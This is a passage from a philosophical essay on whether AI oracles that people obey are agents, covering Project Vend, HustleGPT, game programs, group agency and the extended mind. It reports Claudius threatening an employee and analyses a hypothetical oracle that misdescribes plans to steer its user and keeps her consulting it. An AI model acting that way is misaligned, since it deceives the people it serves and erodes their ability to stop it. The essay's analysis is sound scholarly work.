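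The staff were actuators for the shop's manager, called Claudius, but it also had actuators of its own. Its price changes took effect without anyone's help, and it could send a message or place an order as part of its own running loop. In Fall's case, nothing more could happen until Fall returned to the chat window. Without people to carry out instructions, Fall's version would have stopped completely, while the shop would have gone on setting prices and answering customers until the shelves were empty.

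Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't report how often the staff refused a request. They fulfilled some that a shopkeeper would have questioned, including orders for metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and let employees talk it into discounts. The business lost money. Claudius also referred to a conversation about restocking with a person who didn't exist, and when a real employee of Andon Labs pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It would be reasonable to replace people who carried out instructions unreliably, but Claudius had its facts wrong.

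The people who instructed Claude asked it to make a profit, but that goal didn't fully determine what happened. Anthropic suggested that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. If so, a tendency to please whoever was asking, which nobody had put in the instructions, competed with the goal of profit. This is only Anthropic's guess, and incompetence would explain some of the same losses.

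In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it used newer Claude models with better tools, gave Claudius an AI "chief executive" to report to, and opened machines in other cities. The shops did much better, and Anthropic credited this partly to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers. People designed those procedures, so they were partly responsible for the improvement.

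Anthropic assessed Claudius much as a firm would assess a disappointing manager, and concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius. But it also blamed the model's instructions and tools, and expected that improving them would fix many of the mistakes. Anthropic therefore held both the model and the people who had set it up responsible, and gave the staff who filled the shelves neither credit nor blame.

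### The cases compared

| Case | Who set the goal | Refusals and changes by the person | How the system picked its output | Who got the credit or blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Its developers, through training | None reported; the match depended on obedience | Search, favouring a high estimated chance of winning | The program |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Its developers | None shown; Kasparov suspected human help | Search, scoring positions on over 8,000 factors | The machine, and people if they had interfered |
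| HustleGPT, 2023 | Fall, in his prompt | Changed a web address that cost too much | A language model's reply to the role it was given; whether it weighed effects is unknown | "Boss", "partner" or tool, depending on the writer |
| Echoborgs, 2015 | The researchers | None reported from the speakers; researchers replaced some answers | Usually drawn from past conversations | The speaker, unless people knew about the chatbot |
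| Project Vend, 2025 | The people who wrote the instructions | Not counted | A language model with tools, perhaps inclined to please customers | The model and its set-up |

The actuator argument works best for the two board games. It explains why nobody thought that Huang had beaten Lee Sedol, and why a mechanical arm in his chair would have left the result unchanged. It works less well for HustleGPT, where the person who was supposedly just the actuator drew the crowd that brought in most of the money. The echoborgs are a serious problem for the strong claim, that an oracle is as much an agent as anything else whenever someone acts on its answer. They don't refute the weak claim, which requires both that the software choose by predicted results and that a person do what it outputs. Cleverbot, as described here, doesn't choose that way, though a chess classifier that grades moves would.

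The reply that the goals come from the person fits Fall's case as far as wanting money goes. It also fits the board games, if "the person" means the developers and not the person sitting at the board. It fits less well with the choice of eco-friendly gadgets, which Fall hadn't asked for, and even less well with Claudius's discounts, which went against the goal in Claudius's instructions.

The reply about human judgement explains very little here. None of the records shows anyone refusing an instruction because it was a bad idea. But Huang and the graduate students had agreed in advance to obey, and Fall had made a public show of obeying, so the cases are much weaker evidence about ordinary users than the studies of advice-taking are. The stakes were also low. Fall did some screening in advance by ruling out anything illegal, and we don't know what he would have done if GPT-4 had told him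 to empty his savings account.

Mattmacdermott replied that an oracle doesn't fit its answers to what people will do with them. This is partly right about every case except perhaps the two language models. Neither AlphaGo nor Deep Blue was trying to manage its operator, and Cleverbot wasn't trying to manage anyone. But the two game programs were choosing moves to beat Lee and Kasparov. The reply fits Claudius worst. When Claudius sent a customer a discount code, the message itself granted the discount, and the only person who had to act on it was the customer who wanted it.

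## Whether the agent is the model, the pair or neither

Journalists disagreed about whether HustleGPT was Fall's boss, his partner or his tool. They had much the same facts, and may only have drawn the agent's boundary in different places. Some writers think questions about agency always depend on where someone draws that boundary.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the general case. Most of them are researchers at Google DeepMind. They start from a standard definition, on which a system has agency if it meets four conditions:

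1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. Its actions originate inside that boundary.
3. It has a goal.
4. It adapts what it does to what it receives, in pursuit of that goal.

They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to discuss where an agent's boundary lies. A person holding a stick can use it to feel or to push, so whether the stick is part of the person depends on the activity. The paper also describes a wrecking ball knocking over a wall to discuss the source of an action. You could call falling over the wall's action, but the push came from the ball and its operator. Goals are the hardest case, because you can describe anything as if it had one. A broken thermostat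 that always sets the room to 20°C might "want" 20°C, and a rock might "want" to convince everybody that it is a rock. Adaptation depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

If the boundary is drawn around the clinic's question-answering software, the manager's messages go in, text comes out, and the manager is part of the surroundings. The text originates in the software, but only after she types something. If a goal has to last from one question to the next, the software has none, because it would help her just as readily with the grudge. If a goal in the prompt is enough, the software has the manager's goal for the length of one reply. It always gives the same answer to the same question, so it doesn't adapt on the stricter standard.

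If the boundary goes around the pair, her questions and its answers become internal signals. The input is now a full waiting room, and the output is a changed rota. Nobody outside has to prompt the pair, and the goal stays in her notebook between visits. Given the same queue as two weeks ago, the pair may act differently because her notes have changed. A very strict observer could object that the rule for using the notes has not changed, but the pair meets the four conditions on more of the plausible standards than the software does.

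Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have yet to define a reference frame mathematically. Their examples make a good case that the boundary is a choice, but don't show that every choice is equally good. Abel and colleagues also don't settle how to pick a frame.

### Predicting the clinic

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to choose among these options. You can predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits, from its design, or by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. He called this last method the intentional stance. He counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system, whatever its internal workings.

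The clinic makes ten yes-or-no decisions, which gives 1,024 possible plans, so an outsider guessing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming next month's plan. If she assumes that the clinic wants an average wait under twenty minutes, which 64 plans achieve, her chance rises to 1 in 64. If she assumes that it wants the shortest possible wait and is competent enough to find it, she can work out the plan without knowing whether a person or a program chose it. The pair therefore passes Dennett's test easily when the manager is obedient, because he enters every choice in the rota unchanged. If he ignored half of the plans at random, the outsider's predictions would get worse and the pair would be a weaker candidate for agency.

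The software passes too, since you can predict its text by asking what a good planner would recommend. Even a system that only forecasts might pass, if you assume that it knows a lot and wants to be accurate. The manager is harder to classify, because anyone who can see her screen can predict what she will do to the rota from the single rule that she follows the software's advice, without crediting her with any beliefs about queues. This makes her look less like an agent, at least at work, although you would still need to know what she wants in order to predict what she asks.

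Dennett's test therefore doesn't settle whether the agent is the software or the pair. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the idea, accepts that the stance is optional and that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List, a philosopher who works on groups, writes that being an agent means actually having something like beliefs and goals and acting on them. He thinks that successfully predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals is only evidence that it does.

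If agency depends on what is inside a system, an oracle could still be an agent after losing its manager. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out what it intends. By analogy, an oracle that chose every word for its influence would still be an agent if nobody read its answers. But we already know that brains have intentions, so the analogy doesn't help to show that a particular oracle has them.

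Language models also make it harder to say what the beliefs and goals are. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), treating the models as having beliefs is often helpful but can be much harder to do well than with people or animals. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, list reasons to doubt that agents built on language models have a stable identity: the models keep no state of their own, their outputs vary at random, and small changes in wording can change what they do. Newer systems may be more stable, but as far as the criticism holds, it favours the pair over the model as the agent, because the manager's notebook supplies the continuity that the model lacks.

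### Whether the pair is a group agent

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some organised groups, such as companies and courts, really are agents over and above their members. List's 2021 paper gives three conditions for any agent, whether human, animal, machine or group:

- It has states that represent how things are.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be.
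- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three.

The pair also meets these conditions. The appointment log, the forecasts and the notebook represent the clinic as it is, the target at the top of the page represents the clinic she wants, and she can change the rota. The oracle by itself has states that represent how things are, but the truth rule, the plan rule and the influence rule differ on whether it also has states that represent how it wants them to be.

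An agent made of two parts isn't necessarily a group agent. List reserves group agency for collectives whose behaviour we can't explain without crediting the whole with goals. His examples of people who fall short of this include workers on strike and villagers who provide something for everyone's use. They cooperate, and may share intentions, but each remains a separate agent. In the clinic, she set the goal of short waits, the software picked the plan that would cut waits most, and she carried it out. That explains every change to the rota without crediting the pair with goals.

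A company can hold a view that isn't simply the majority view of its members. Suppose a clinic's three board members agree that it should buy a booking system if and only if the system would cut waits and the clinic can afford it. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks it would cut waits but costs too much, and the third thinks it is affordable but wouldn't cut waits. Majorities believe that it would cut waits and that it is affordable, but a majority is against buying it, so a board that adopted every majority view would contradict itself. As the philosopher Tuomela explains in his review of *Group Agency*, List and Pettit prove a general version of this. No method of combining opinions can accept every consistent set of individual views, weigh all members equally, treat all propositions alike and always give a consistent result. To avoid contradictions, they prefer to give some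 propositions priority. If the board votes on the two conditions and lets those votes settle the decision, it buys the system although two of its three members are against it.

Something similar can happen with the manager and the oracle if they divide the judgements between them. Suppose she rules that the walk-in hour may close only if its urgent patients can be seen elsewhere, and she has agreed to leave all forecasts to the software. It forecasts that they can. She doubts this but closes the hour as agreed. On her own she would have kept it open, and the software doesn't judge which closures are acceptable, so the decision comes from the arrangement and from neither part alone. This pair is a better candidate for a group agent than one in which she carries out whatever plan appears on the screen. Complete obedience of that kind makes the pair a poor example of a group, even though the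 actuator argument needs her obedience to make the pair an agent.

Group agents also need members, and it isn't clear that the oracle can be one. According to Tuomela's review, in the basic case people form a group by jointly intending to pursue a goal, and then authorise it to represent them or knowingly act for its ends. The manager can do these things. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. List allows that people can contribute to a group's actions merely as parts of its structure, even without knowing it. The oracle might contribute in this way, like the voting rule in a board's constitution. In that case the manager is the group's only member, and it is hard to see how the group differs from a manager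 with a useful procedure.

Philosophers are still working on cases that combine people and AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made of humans and AI can be blameworthy.

### The oracle as part of the manager

If the pair is just the manager with better equipment, the oracle might be part of her mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers allowed for this possibility in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. Their main example, Otto, has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the address before he looked it up. They count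 it as a belief because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, automatically trusts what he reads in it, and wrote the address there because he had already accepted it.

The manager trusts the oracle's answers automatically, but she consults it only every two weeks. Its plans are also new to her, whereas Otto's notebook contains what he once believed. The manager's own notebook fits the theory much better than the oracle does. A driver who follows her phone's directions on every journey is closer to Otto, although the directions are new to her as well. Clark and Chalmers allow that even another person's mind could in principle serve the same role as Otto's notebook, given enough trust, reliance and access.

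If the oracle did qualify as part of the manager, she would be the only agent. This is close to what the defenders of oracles wanted when they replied that the goals are hers. But the planning software's choices would also be hers, so she couldn't truthfully tell the receptionist that the software had decided to take away the lunch break.

The idea also fails if the oracle follows the influence rule. In the earlier example, such an oracle called the reorganisation "a small change to the booking template" because the manager was more likely to accept it that way. A notebook that reworded its own entries to get Otto to do things would be more like a bad adviser than a memory. The automatic trust that would make the oracle part of the manager's mind would also lead her to accept the misdescription without checking it.

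### Kinds and degrees

So far the question has been whether something is an agent, yes or no. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, instead list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and treat each agent as a point in a seven-dimensional space. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have some claim to be called agents, though they rank low on these capacities. For a planning oracle used in the clinic that keeps no memory between questions, the profile is roughly as follows.

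| Capacity | The oracle alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the situation | What the question and the log contain | Also what the manager notices in the waiting room |
| Having goals | Hers, for one reply | Hers, from visit to visit |
| Expecting results | Forecasts what each plan would do | The same |
| Deciding | Picks a plan but can't start it | Picks one and starts it |
| Planning and monitoring | Plans, but can't check progress | Plans and checks |
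| Learning from results | None | Through her notes |
| Autonomy | Waits for a question | Needs no prompting from outside |

The manager adds to every capacity except forecasting, but the oracle alone has most of the capacities to some degree. On this approach, the oracle and the pair are both agents to some degree, and the pair is more of an agent than the oracle.

Chai and Railton also describe systems that use a person as their actuator. A program in a pair of smart glasses might watch someone do a repair, tell her the next step, and adjust its instructions based on what she does. They count it as a "situated" agent, which perceives its surroundings directly but affects them only through the person it talks to. An "embodied" agent, such as a robot, can move things itself. They call chatbots without tools "query-answering agents", which cannot act directly on the world. The glasses and the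 clinic's oracle both need a person to carry out their instructions, but the glasses observe the result directly, while the oracle receives only what the manager types in. If she leaves out the complaints about the walk-in hour, its next plan won't take them into account.

The profile is more informative than a yes or a no, but it leaves out a distinction that mattered earlier. An oracle that ranks plans on the assumption that people obey could have the same entry under "deciding" as one that words its advice to get them to obey, though only the second has a reason to mislead the manager.

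### People who act for someone else unknowingly

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime counts as having committed it. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and the nurse's small child later gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held the mother guilty of murder. In this doctrine the "agent" is the person who is used, whereas in AI the agent is the one that chooses.

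The structure resembles the actuator argument, with the oracle as the mother and the manager as the nurse, but the match is poor. The doctrine needs a wrongdoer with a guilty mind, and an oracle that reports the truth about two plans intends nothing. Software also isn't a person in criminal law. The manager isn't unwitting, because she knows that she is moving a nurse's shift and why. English courts are reluctant to attribute such a person's act to someone else. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of Kennedy, who had prepared a heroin injection for another man. The man had injected himself and died, and the Lords held that he had made a free and informed choice.

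The oracle's influence on the manager doesn't change this by itself. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a psychology paper, discusses how magicians steer a spectator towards one card while leaving the others available. It argues that if any outside influence on a choice cancelled a person's agency, almost no choice would be left. A manager whom the oracle has nudged towards reminder calls has still chosen them.

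The doctrine comes closest to applying when the software misdescribes the reorganisation, because the manager then doesn't know what she is carrying out. If a developer had written the false description on purpose, and the result were a crime, the developer would correspond to the mother and the software to the bottle. If the description came out of training and nobody intended it, there is no wrongdoer to hold responsible under the doctrine. List illustrates this kind of responsibility gap with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody adequately responsible. He tentatively suggests that some AI systems might one day bear responsibility themselves, as companies can. On his account, a manager who acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion bears some responsibility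 in any case.

### Whether the choice of frame makes the question empty

A critic can object that if the agent is the software in one frame, the pair in another and the manager in a third, and the choice of frame is arbitrary, then we learn only about the speaker, not the clinic, when someone calls the oracle an agent. Abel and colleagues' example of a rock strengthens the objection, because the rock also has a goal in some frame. They suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, which would presumably rule out the rock. This would help less with the clinic, where both the software and the pair are predictable.

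A better reply is that some facts are the same in every frame. In physics, a car's speed depends on whether you measure it from the road or from another car, but whether the two cars collide doesn't. In the clinic, one such fact is whether the oracle's answers track their effects. A tester can ask the same question twice, changing only how willing the manager is to follow each plan, and compare the two printouts. Observers who disagree about whether the printed advice is an agent's action or a signal inside a larger agent can still agree on whether it changed.

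This reply is limited because it borrows Kenton and colleagues' test, whose results depend on the choice of variables. Abel and colleagues cite that dependence in support of their own view. But the choice affects which experiments people run and what they call the results, not how a given experiment turns out. It can still do harm, because an observer who treats the manager and the software as a single agent has no particular reason to look at what passes between them, and so could miss the software misleading the manager.

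Who can stop the process is another fact that an observer can check without an opinion about agency. If the manager goes on holiday for two weeks and nobody replaces her, the rota stays as it was, but if the software has access to the bookings, it keeps changing them while she is away, as Claudius could keep changing prices in Anthropic's shop.

A manager who carries out an oracle's answers can stop by no longer consulting it, but that power makes no difference unless she becomes willing to use it. An oracle that chose its answers for their effects could choose ones that keep her coming back, so whether she would stop may depend on whether the oracle chooses answers this way. Each user's power also shrinks as the number of users grows. If a navigation app sends a whole motorway's traffic down one side street, a driver who ignores it removes only one car, while the company that runs the app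 can clear the street by changing the directions.
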